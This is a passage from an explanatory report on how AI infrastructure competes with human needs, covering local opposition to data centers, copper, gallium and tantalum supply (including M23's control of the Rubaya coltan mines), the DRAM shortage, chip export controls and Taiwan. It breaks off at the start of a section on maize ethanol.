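
- The consumption and scarcity of resources was the theme of 42.8 percent.
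- Another 34.2 percent concerned contested approvals and secrecy.
- Political opposition, including calls for a national pause, made up about 13 percent.
- About 8 percent asked who would profit and who would pay.

The method is biased toward the first result. The researchers gave the model a rule to label any post expressing concern about water or electricity as "against", so a supporter who worried about water could be counted as an opponent and enlarge that group's resource theme. The program also grouped the model's short explanations of each post rather than the posts themselves, and the explanations may have repeated the wording of the rules. The themes also overlapped, with "electricity" among the leading terms in three of the four.

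The study shows that secrecy is a large complaint in its own right, although Reddit users are not typical of the public and some of the posts concern Canada. Residents of The Dalles had the same complaint when their city went to court to hide Google's water use.

### Quality of life and the AI industry

Two other studies suggest that stated reasons are only part of the explanation. In November 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what a large facility in their area would do to electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. It also asked whether they would support a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory or a warehouse. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the survey, then examined which beliefs correlated with support.

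People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who expected it to raise them. That difference shrank by about half once Ansolabehere accounted for their other beliefs. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

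"Quality of life" is a broad term, though. Someone who expects low water pressure or high bills might well answer that life will get worse, so the measured effect of quality of life would include part of the effect of worries about resources. The survey had no separate question about water. People may also decide they dislike a project first and then predict that it will make life worse. Two-thirds of respondents expected higher electricity prices, so that expectation does little to distinguish supporters from opponents, even if it matters a lot to them.

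On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants and 0.57 for car factories. Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The institute ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear power plants. It found that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but judged the AI industry at large when they considered a data center.

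Randomization makes it unlikely that the difference arose because one group happened to be more hostile than another. It does not show that the same thing drives votes in a real town, where residents know the site and the developer. The institute's findings may differ from Harvard's partly because the institute began its studies in June 2026, after opposition had risen sharply.

The experiment and the Annenberg survey answer different questions, so their results can also be reconciled. Suppose 40 percent of people distrust AI companies all year. In January, few of them connect that distrust with a data center on the edge of town, but by July, after months of news about data centers, most do. Opposition to data centers would have risen with no change in views of AI, and that opposition would still reflect distrust of the industry. One Annenberg finding fits this account less well, since heavy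 users of AI were more hopeful about the technology but no more supportive of a data center nearby. Clark and Halsey found frequent users more supportive in December 2025, so the link between AI use and support may have weakened as the issue became better known.

### Can better information or money change minds?

Clark and Halsey tested whether putting data centers' water and power use in context would reduce opposition, as it should if people oppose them mainly because they misjudge those amounts. All 2,247 registered voters in the study read how much water and electricity a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used in one month. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses, and another third that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or one aluminum smelter. Opposition was above 60 percent in all three groups. However, comparisons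 like these may not be very reassuring, since 100,000 homes sounds like a lot.

Promises about electricity bills may work better. The Rainey Center, a right-leaning policy group, found that voters became more supportive of data centers when they heard about policies such as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promise to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. Its president told Heatmap that the public objects to paying for data centers rather than to the centers themselves.

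The National Security Institute asked non-supporters what one-time tax rebate would win them over, and the median answer was $10,000. About a fifth said it would take more than $1 million. Data centers account for about $11 a month of the capacity charge for the example household on PJM's grid, so $10,000 would cover that cost for about 75 years. Answers to hypothetical offers are unreliable, but these sums suggest that people have more in mind than their electricity bills.

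### Solar farms and data centers

Counties that restrict data centers often restrict projects that supply electricity too. Bommarito found county boards in Iowa, Indiana and Colorado that had put data centers, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries under a single moratorium. Solar farms and wind turbines use almost no water and add power to the grid, so competition for water or electricity cannot explain the opposition to them. They do take up land and change the view. In Heatmap's polling, people who strongly oppose clean energy are also the most likely to oppose data centers (*Trump Country Turns on Data Centers*).

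This suggests that part of the conflict is an older rural resistance to large projects that serve people elsewhere. That resistance would probably exist even if data centers made their own power and needed no water. In Colleton County, South Carolina, a resident suing over rules that favor data centers listed light, water and noise pollution among his reasons. He wanted to protect the area's starry skies and natural quiet.

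### Does more strain bring more opposition?

No published study appears to compare US counties to see whether water stress, electricity prices or the number of existing data centers predicts opposition. The nearest evidence is a count by Heatmap Pro, in which 55 percent of contested projects were in thinly populated, Republican-voting areas. Many of these areas have few or no data centers, unlike Northern Virginia, which has had them for decades. The pattern could mean that unfamiliarity with data centers causes more conflict than strain on water and electricity does. It could also reflect where developers now want to build, because Heatmap Pro's count leaves out projects that nobody opposed.

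*What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) used language models to simulate residents. Among them, net support for data centers was 41 percentage points in Taylor County, Texas, and minus 5 in Loudoun County. These answers reflect what the models learned about such places and are not evidence of what actual residents think.

Polls of real people have not found large regional differences. Clark and Halsey found similar opposition in California, New York, Texas and Florida, though states are too large for this comparison to show the effect of a strained water system. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found that only a small fraction of opponents live near a data center (Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026)). But few Americans of any opinion live near one, so this doesn't show that opponents have little at stake. People who live far away may also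 share a grid with data centers and pay for it.

A list of places with moratoria would not be enough to test whether water scarcity causes conflict over data centers. *Balancing Bits and Drops* calculates that nearly 75 percent of US data centers already experience water stress in at least one month of the year, so finding the same share among contested sites would show no link.

A study that could settle the question would need several parts:

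1. **Every proposal.** Researchers would list all data centers proposed since about 2023, including those that nobody opposed, and record any lawsuit, organized group, moratorium or withdrawal. They would add similar counties with no proposal, to catch cases like Boise.
2. **Strain before the dispute.** For each county they would measure spare water capacity on the peak day, recent changes in electricity bills, and existing data centers. Akinade and colleagues' index of peak-day pressure on a utility would suit the water part.
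3. **Fair comparisons.** They would compare counties within the same state, because state law decides who may pass a moratorium. They would also adjust for population density, income, party and whether a neighboring county had already acted.
4. **A sudden change.** The most convincing evidence would come from neighboring counties whose utilities raised bills by different amounts, or from a drought that hit one water system and spared the next. If opposition then rose more in the strained county, scarcity would be a likely cause.
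5. **Other projects.** The researchers would repeat the analysis for warehouses and solar farms. If water stress predicted opposition to those just as well, it would probably be standing in for something else about the county.

Most of the data needed already exists. Bommarito has published an inventory of moratoria, and Heatmap Pro tracks contested projects. *Before Breaking Ground* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the organization's own trackers of local ordinances and moratoria. The hardest part would be finding proposals that were approved with little public attention, since developers often keep them secret and reporters rarely cover them.

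## Copper, gallium and tantalum

People who objected to data centers in Boise or Prince William County expected to live near them. The metals inside a data center often come from another continent, so competition for them affects different people. Copper is in nearly every home, car and power line. Gallium and tantalum go into small electronic parts. China refines almost all gallium, and an armed group controls some of the mines that produce tantalum. Of the three metals, copper overlaps most with human needs, so it should cause the most conflict if more overlap brings more conflict.

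### Copper

Data centers use copper in their power cables, transformers, circuit boards and often their cooling equipment. Homes need it for wiring and plumbing. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* attributes about 75 percent of the growth in demand for key energy minerals in 2025 to energy uses such as grids, electric cars and solar panels. According to Breakthrough Energy's *Global copper supplies won’t keep up with demand*, China's expanding grid was the largest source of growth in copper demand in the two years before the IEA's 2025 outlook.

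Data centers account for little of the world's copper use. For a rough estimate, suppose a new data center takes 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity and runs at three-quarters of capacity on average. The growth in data centers' electricity use in 2025 would then mean about 11 GW of new capacity and 320,000 tonnes of copper, a little over 1 percent of the roughly 28 million tonnes the world uses each year. If data centers' electricity use doubles to about 1,000 TWh by 2030, as the IEA projects, they would need around 470,000 tonnes a year, or 1.7 percent of today's total. In 2025 the IEA estimated a similar share for 2030, up to about 2 percent. AI would account for only part of this.

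The IEA expects annual copper demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040. It also estimates that existing and announced mines could supply about 25 percent less copper than projected demand in 2035, compared with a gap of 30 percent in its previous outlook. If data centers used no copper, the gap would still be about 23 percent. The gap is not a forecast of an actual shortage, because higher prices would encourage recycling, new mines and the use of aluminum instead.

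New mines take more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production, according to the IEA. BEST Magazine's *Lithium and copper supply below demand global critical minerals outlook reports* lists poorer ore, rising costs and few new discoveries as other obstacles.

So far, ordinary users are affected mainly through price. If copper rose by $2,000 a tonne, a new house containing 150 kilograms of it would cost $300 more to build. That would stop very few people from buying a home, but the price increase could matter more to a poor country extending its grid to villages without electricity.

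Copper's closest connection to food is through sulfuric acid, which some producers use to dissolve copper out of ore and which fertilizer makers also need. Half of the world's seaborne trade in sulfur, which is used to make the acid, passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The IEA reports that the conflict in the Middle East disrupted exports and raised the price of the acid for both industries. Copper producers and fertilizer makers were competing for the same input, but the war caused the shortage.

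### China's controls on gallium and germanium

The main processors in AI servers are silicon. Gallium arsenide is used in the tiny lasers that send data through optical fiber, and gallium nitride chips convert electricity with little loss. Germanium improves the fiber. Outside data centers, gallium goes into LEDs, solar cells, phones and medical equipment.

Integrated circuits accounted for 73 percent of US gallium consumption in 2025, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary. That category combines high-performance computers with defense and telecommunications equipment, so the figure doesn't show how much gallium data centers use. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centers' gallium demand in 2030 would equal about a tenth of then-current world supply, a much larger share than for copper.

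China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025. Its government began requiring export licenses for gallium in August 2023, then banned exports of the metal to the United States in December 2024. The table compares these steps with the average US import price given in Schnebele's summary.

| Year | China's controls | US import price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | $277 |
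| 2022 | None | $432 |
| 2023 | Licenses from August | $365 |
| 2024 | Licenses; US ban from December | $439 |
| 2025 | US ban until November | $580 |

Prices inside China rose too, from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) attributes this to the controls, which made it hard for foreign buyers to rebuild their stocks. But the controls can't have caused every price increase, since the US import price had already jumped in 2022.

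The ban also covered germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Many observers saw it as retaliation for wider US restrictions on exports of chip technology to China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended the ban for a year. On November 24, 2026, three days before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by only two months, to January 27, 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)).

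American buyers still need export licenses, and the ban on sales to the US military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The wider trade truce expires on January 10. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods the day after China said it would extend the suspension of its export ban.

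The ban made gallium more expensive, but American manufacturers could still get it. They used about 19,000 kilograms in 2025, slightly more than the year before, and imports of the metal more than doubled. The United States had already been buying most of its gallium metal from Canada, Japan and Germany. At the 2025 import price, that year's consumption was worth about $11 million.

### Why gallium supply grows slowly

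Gallium isn't especially rare, but producers recover most of it while turning bauxite, the ore of aluminum, into alumina. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so a refinery must process at least 20,000 tonnes of ore to get one tonne of gallium. Nobody would build a refinery that size just for the gallium. As the IEA points out about germanium, a by-product of zinc and coal, a higher price for a by-product has little effect on output when the main product earns most of the money.

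Existing refineries can add equipment to recover more gallium, which should take a few years, compared with a decade or more for a copper mine. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. Schnebele's summary also shows a lot of unused capacity. China could make 1.6 million kilograms a year and made about 900,000 in 2025. Plants elsewhere could make roughly 120,000 kilograms, more than six times US consumption, but made about 9,000.

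Many of those foreign plants have been idle for years. Germany stopped primary production in 2016, Hungary in 2015 and Kazakhstan in 2013. A company that reopened one would be taking a risk, because China could lift its controls and let the price fall again. Governments are therefore paying for some of the new supply. The US Department of War granted $29.9 million toward one demonstration plant in Louisiana, about twice the value of all the gallium metal the country imported in 2025.

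### The Rubaya mines

Manufacturers use tantalum to make small, reliable capacitors, which store a little electric charge and keep the voltage steady for nearby chips. Servers contain them, as do phones, cars and medical devices. The metal is extracted from an ore called coltan, and about 60 percent of the world's tantalum in 2024 came from Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to USGS figures cited by Swissinfo.

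Around 15 percent of world supply comes from mines near Rubaya, a town in eastern Congo. The March 23 Movement (M23), a rebel group with support from Rwanda's army, captured them on April 30, 2024. The UN Group of Experts on the DRC's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2024) describes how M23 ran the business:

1. It set up a "ministry" that sold annual permits for $25 to diggers and $250 to traders.
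2. It doubled the diggers' wages, which persuaded most of them to stay. About 10,000 people worked in Rubaya's mining business.
3. Its fighters patrolled the mines and detained people who sold to traders it had not approved.
4. It taxed coltan at $7 a kilogram.
5. Convoys took the ore to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production. M23 forced local people to widen the roads for the trucks.

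The experts estimate that the trade amounts to about 120 tonnes a month and that M23 earns at least $800,000 a month from taxing it. This is consistent with a tax of $7 per kilogram, which would bring in $840,000 on 120,000 kilograms. Banchereau (2024), in *Rebel group in Congo generates $300,000 monthly in seized mining area*, reported an earlier UN estimate of $300,000 a month. The higher figure is based on accounts from witnesses who watched the convoys from May to October 2024.

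M23 has since taken more mines. By late 2025 it controlled nearly half of the coltan and tin ore production in the neighboring province of South Kivu, according to the UN Group of Experts on the DRC's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025). Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in June 2025, but in July 2026 the UN experts reported that all sides were breaking its terms (Mcmakin, 2026, *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo*).

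### How much of this is due to AI?

Very little of Rubaya's coltan can be traced to AI. The campaign group Global Witness spent a year following the ore through Rwanda to smelters in China and Kazakhstan. In findings republished by allAfrica (2026), it lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose products may contain the ore, along with Toyota, Sony and Vodafone. Smelters mix ore from many mines, and the capacitors made from it can end up in a car as easily as in a server.

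Even if AI used a fairly large share of the world's tantalum, it would account for only a small part of M23's income. If data centers bought 5 percent of the supply, a proportional share of the $800,000 would be $40,000 a month. M23's tax is also a fixed amount per kilogram, so a price increase caused by AI would bring M23 more money only if it raised the tax or sold more ore.

The war has other causes and is much older than the AI boom. Eastern Congo has been at war for nearly three decades, and M23's current campaign began around 2022, two years before the group took Rubaya. Its leaders want to govern an autonomous region. Rwanda says its military measures are defensive and wants Congo to act against the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group based in Congo. But the ore may give some of those involved a reason to keep fighting. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026), a report on the outsourcing of security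 in the conflict, describes coltan as Rwanda's "de facto reward".

Electronics companies rely on tracing schemes to avoid this ore. The largest in the region, ITSCI, stopped tagging minerals in the territory around Rubaya in May 2024. Global Witness found that much of the smuggled coltan still seems to leave Rwanda with ITSCI documents that describe it as Rwandan. In a reply to the UN experts about tin ore, ITSCI points out that Rwanda's national export figures include minerals outside the ITSCI scheme.

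### Water and land near the mines

People at Rubaya suffer harms that the metal's buyers do not. Miners dig by hand in steep, unstable ground, and landslides have killed hundreds of people. Some people there told Global Witness that M23 beats anyone who disobeys. Amnesty International has documented further abuses of miners and argues that M23 and Rwanda may be committing the war crime of pillage by taking coltan and gold (allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026)).

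Copper mining causes a different kind of damage because of its scale. If ore is 0.5 percent copper, a mine must dig up and crush 200 tonnes of it for each tonne of metal. A 100 MW data center with 3,000 tonnes of copper would require about 600,000 tonnes of ore, nearly all of which ends up as waste. As ore gets poorer, the waste per tonne of copper rises.

Mines often store this waste as wet sludge behind dams. In February 2025 one of these dams failed at a Chinese-owned copper mine in Zambia, and acidic waste flowed into the Kafue River. The Associated Press reported that the authorities shut off the water supply to Kitwe, a city of about 700,000 people. Residents did go without a necessity, at least for a time. If data centers account for 1 to 2 percent of copper demand, AI's part in such harm is small but not zero.

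Copper mines also cause political conflict. In 2023, mass protests broke out in Panama over the contract and environmental effects of a mine that produced more than 1 percent of the world's copper. The supreme court then struck down the contract, and the government ordered the mine to close.

Gallium adds little damage of its own, since it comes from ore that aluminum producers would have dug up anyway.

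### Does overlap explain the pattern?

| Metal | Main uses outside data centers | Who controls supply | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Homes, grids, vehicles | Mining companies in many countries | Higher prices; pollution and protests near mines |
| Gallium | Small electronic parts | China | Export controls and higher prices |
| Tantalum | Small electronic parts | M23, for about 15 percent of supply | Violence and forced labor |

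Of the three metals, copper overlaps most with ordinary human needs, but there is less conflict over who gets it than over gallium. No government has cut off a rival's copper to gain an advantage in AI, and no army needs to capture a particular mine to supply its country's homes. This counts against the view that more overlap brings more conflict. Copper compares less well on conflict around its mines, which have deprived people of clean water and caused mass protests, partly because the world uses so much of the metal.

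Concentrated supply explains the gallium dispute better. China could threaten American buyers because it made almost all the world's gallium and chip makers had few good substitutes. The IEA's list of the materials most exposed to disruption includes gallium and germanium but not copper or tantalum. Concentration was not enough by itself, since China dominated the market for years before 2023 without restricting exports. The quarrel over chips gave it a reason to start.

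Weak government control explains more about Rubaya. Mines in Brazil and Australia produce tantalum for the same electronics industry without paying taxes to rebels. Congo is the world's largest cobalt producer, and its government has limited cobalt exports with quotas, much as China limited gallium exports with licenses. The Congolese government could not do the same with Rubaya's coltan because it had lost control of the mines. Foreign intervention mattered too, since Rwandan troops helped M23 capture Rubaya.

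These explanations don't fully explain the waste dam failure in Zambia, where the government controlled the area, or the dispute in Panama, which was about whether a mine should exist at all. Three metals are also too few to measure how much each cause contributes, although research on resources and war has compared many more cases.

The remedies differ as well. At the 2025 import price, the United States could stockpile a five-year supply of gallium for about $55 million, less than the copper in two large data centers might cost. That would protect its manufacturers from another Chinese ban. Stockpiling tantalum would not help the diggers at Rubaya, who need safer mines and a government that can keep armed groups away.

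## The memory shortage and the contest over AI chips

An AI server needs processors to do the calculations and memory to hold the data they work on. Phones, laptops, cars and medical scanners also need memory, and its price has risen about sixfold since the summer of 2025. Hardly anyone needs an AI processor at home, yet governments compete much harder over AI processors than over memory. Some people fear a war over Taiwan, which produces most AI processors.

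### Two kinds of memory from the same wafers

Most devices use DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds data only while the power is on. AI processors need a faster version, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking DRAM chips, and they place the stack right beside the processor. HBM and ordinary DRAM are made from the same silicon wafers, thin discs that each yield hundreds of chips, and compete for space in the same factories. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

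A gigabyte of HBM takes up much more of a wafer than a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Each chip in an HBM stack needs room for vertical connections, and one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 3 percent chance of failing, about 31 percent of 12-layer stacks would be useless.

In August 2026 a Micron engineer said that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes roughly three times as much wafer per gigabyte as the current standard for ordinary memory, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026). An earlier report from TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, put the ratio at four to one, but the firm's forecasts suggest that three is closer. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (TrendForce, 2026) forecasts that HBM will take 22 percent of wafers at the end of 2026 but supply only 9 percent of the memory, which works out at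 2.9 times as much wafer per gigabyte as other memory.

Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a day and gets 3,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory from each, or 300,000 gigabytes in all. If it moves 20 of those wafers to HBM, they yield 20,000 gigabytes of HBM instead of 60,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The factory's output of ordinary memory falls by a fifth, to 240,000 gigabytes, and its total output falls by 13 percent. The missing 60,000 gigabytes would have supplied 5,000 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

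The price could rise by far more than a fifth, because a phone maker cannot leave the memory out. If buyers cut their purchases by 10 percent each time the price doubled, the price would have to more than quadruple before demand fell by a fifth.

HBM is only part of the reason for the shortage. TrendForce expects its share of wafers to rise only from 18 to 22 percent during 2026. Data centers also buy huge amounts of ordinary memory for the general-purpose servers that work alongside AI processors. CSIS cites a projection that data centers will use about 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026.

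Early in 2026, server memory became more profitable per wafer than HBM. By July, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly moving spare capacity back to ordinary memory (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). That would not help phone makers much, since most of those chips go into servers.

### Prices since late 2025

Large buyers agree on contract prices with memory makers, usually for a quarter at a time. The price changes below come from TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) and *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The last column applies the midpoint of each range to memory that cost $10 in the third quarter of 2025.

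| Quarter | Change in price of ordinary DRAM | Cost of the same memory |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | up 45–50% | $15 |
| January–March 2026 | up 93–98% | $29 |
| April–June 2026 | up 58–63% (forecast) | $46 |
| July–September 2026 | up 13–18% (estimate) | $53 |
| October–December 2026 | up 10–15% (forecast) | $60 |

Supply barely responded. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers' revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, but shipments had grown by about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Buyers therefore paid about four and a half times as much per unit of memory, on average.

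A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production. The large memory makers have also held back production, putting profit ahead of volume, in what IDC (2026), a market research firm, calls "deliberate supply discipline." They have reason to be careful, because earlier booms ended in price collapses. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, adds that traders and manufacturers have been hoarding chips.

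Price and long-term contracts decide who gets memory. Cloud companies were willing to pay more, and other customers had to match their prices to keep their supply. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 wafers a month, which CSIS equates to about 40 percent of world output, though OpenAI may buy much less.

Some suppliers have largely stopped serving consumers. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand for almost 30 years. Hartware's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* reports that by the summer of 2026, suppliers had also sharply cut production of the type of DRAM used in televisions and home routers.

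### Phones, computers, cars and medical devices

Worldwide smartphone shipments fell 4.1 percent from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, according to IDC figures in I-Connect007's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). The next quarter, the price of an older type of phone memory rose by at least another 70 percent. Small manufacturers have had particular trouble. At Fairphone, a Dutch phone maker, memory now makes up 60 percent of material costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

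Dell expected to raise computer prices by 15 to 20 percent, and Apple's chief executive called the situation "unsustainable" when the company raised prices in June, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Other computer makers reduced the storage in their mainstream models.

Buyers of cheap devices probably lose the most. Suppose a $120 phone contained $12 of memory and a $1,000 phone contained $40. If memory then costs five times as much and the makers pass on the whole increase, the price of the cheap phone rises by 40 percent and that of the expensive one by 16 percent. For many poor people, a cheap phone is their only way to reach a bank. Still, someone who cannot afford a new phone can often keep using the old one for another year.

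A shortage of medical devices would be more serious. In NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), sent on June 3, 2026, nine trade groups warned the US Treasury and Commerce secretaries about the memory shortage. The groups represented carmakers, retailers and others, and two of them represented medical device manufacturers. They wrote that consumers were already facing higher prices, but they warned only of "risks to the production and availability" of cars and medical devices. They did not name any hospital that had gone without equipment.

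The risk to hospitals is plausible. Lander and de Meel (2026) report in *Semiconductor memory constraints are now a structural risk for medtech* that medical devices account for only about 1 percent of chip demand, so their makers have little bargaining power. These companies also depend on older types of memory that suppliers are phasing out, and they buy more than 70 percent of their memory parts from a single approved supplier. Switching parts can require 12 to 24 months of testing and regulatory review. Lander and de Meel work for PwC, which sells advice to such companies, and they give no example of a patient who went without treatment.

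The documented harm from the memory shortage is therefore higher prices, fewer phones and less choice, rather than the loss of a necessity. AI companies are also paying more for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. According to TrendForce (2026), Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, has halved the amount of one kind of memory in some of its next-generation modules because it expects the shortage to continue through 2027.

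### When the shortage might end

Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a post on a hardware blog, gives dates for the main new factories. SK Hynix has brought one forward, but it starts at 10,000 wafers a month, which is less than 0.5% of world output by CSIS's figures. Micron's first new factory in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest, and Samsung's next large one will open in 2028.

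Forecasters disagree about what happens then. Intel's chief executive has said there will be no relief until 2028. Some investors worry instead that the new factories could together produce more memory than anyone wants (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

Memory prices are still rising in late 2026, but more slowly. In November, TrendForce forecast increases of 5 to 10 percent for the first quarter of 2027, slowing to 0 to 5 percent by the second half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*. If prices rise by the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts, memory will cost about seven times as much at the end of 2027 as it did in the summer of 2025.

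Memory can remain hard to get even when its price rises more slowly. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. This forecast seems more likely to describe what some customers will be offered than total output, which had kept growing slightly.

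### Keeping Chinese memory out

The Chinese company CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. By August 2026, HP, Asus and Acer had begun using small amounts of its memory in a few notebooks sold outside the United States, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*. Apple wants permission to buy Chinese memory too.

The Pentagon lists CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, as linked to China's military. In a July letter, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress urged the Commerce Department not to let American companies buy from Chinese memory makers (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026). Restrictions on chipmaking equipment have also slowed the Chinese companies' expansion, according to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast*.

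The weak supply response is therefore partly a political choice. American buyers may be paying more for laptops because of efforts to slow the growth of China's chip industry. It is hard to say how much more, because CXMT might not have had much memory to spare.

### Export controls on AI processors

Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor, costs tens of thousands of dollars and is designed for data centers. People benefit from such chips indirectly, for instance through chatbots or drug research, but don't need them to stay warm or fed. Their production overlaps slightly with that of consumer goods, because some of the same advanced factories also make phone processors.

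The United States began requiring licenses for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It also restricts sales of the machines that make advanced chips and requires licenses for many sales to particular Chinese companies. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

The Commerce Department revised its licensing policy the following month. Exporters now have to certify that American customers come first, as the House Select Committee on China's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026) explains. The committee's chair welcomed this requirement but warned that the memory shortage could undermine it. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered far more AI chips than were available, and each chip would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that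 American companies also wanted.

China's main measures are its controls on gallium and other metals used in chips. In 2023 it also barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged the country's technology companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, hoping to build up Chinese suppliers. Concern about scarcity alone would not explain discouraging these purchases.

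Export controls have created a black market. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors. Prosecutors alleged that people in a related scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. That same month, the president decided to allow some H200 sales to China, so exporters with a license could legally ship the same chip there.

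### Taiwan

Nvidia designs its processors but does not make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's leading AI processors, and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. Building equivalent factories elsewhere takes years and requires machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply.

China's government regards Taiwan as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. A blockade or invasion could cut off most of the supply of new AI processors, along with chips for phones, cars and many other products. It could also draw in the United States, which, like China, has nuclear weapons.

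AI could make such a war more likely if leaders came to believe that advanced AI will bring decisive military power, that access to chips will determine which country gets it first, and that waiting would leave their own country permanently behind. A government that believed all this might see an advantage in cutting off its rival's chips, even if the fighting destroyed TSMC's factories. Each of these beliefs could be mistaken, and leaders might not hold them.

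Chips could also help keep the peace, because Chinese manufacturers depend on Taiwan's factories too. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

### Why more chips might not help

More supply can end a dispute over a necessity. If two towns share a reservoir that is too small, a larger one can give both enough water. A contest for power is harder to settle this way. Suppose one country has 2 million AI processors and its rival has 1 million. If both double their stock, each can do twice as much computing, but the rival still has half as many processors. An export control can even achieve its purpose while making everyone poorer, as long as the other side loses more.

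AI processors therefore count against both the claim that overlap causes conflict and the claim that separate needs would prevent it. They overlap with human needs about as little as any AI input does, but they may carry the greatest risk of war between major powers. Memory overlaps far more with what ordinary people buy, and its shortage has mostly led to higher prices and lobbying.

No country has yet gone to war over AI processors, so this comparison depends on how bad such a war would be. The contest is also about money, since a government concerned only with military power would probably not have exchanged H200 licenses for a share of Nvidia's sales.

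### Chips before AI

Governments cared about chips long before modern AI. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programs bought most of the country's integrated circuits. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. In 2020 Washington cut off Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, from chips made with American technology, mainly because of fears about the security of telephone networks. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC was founded there in 1987.

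The danger over Taiwan would probably exist even if AI had never taken off. AI seems to matter more to the current export controls, which set limits on measures such as calculation speed and memory bandwidth. These limits cover the chips best suited to AI and exclude most chips for cars, phones and appliances.

The earlier disputes don't support a link between overlap and conflict either, since most of them concerned weapons, spying or industrial strength. The closest precedent for a quarrel over a consumer product is the 1986 agreement in which the United States pressed Japan to change how it sold chips, including DRAM, but the American complaint was that Japanese memory was too cheap.

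## Maize for fuel and the food crisis of 2007 and 2008

People can't put off eating the way they can put off buying a phone when memory is expensive. In the 2000s, US energy policy helped turn a large part of the country's maize crop into fuel for cars. Grain prices soared between 2006 and 2008, and people in several countries rioted over food. The crisis is a well-studied case of competition between machines and people for a necessity, though AI had nothing to do with it.

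### How US law put maize into gasoline

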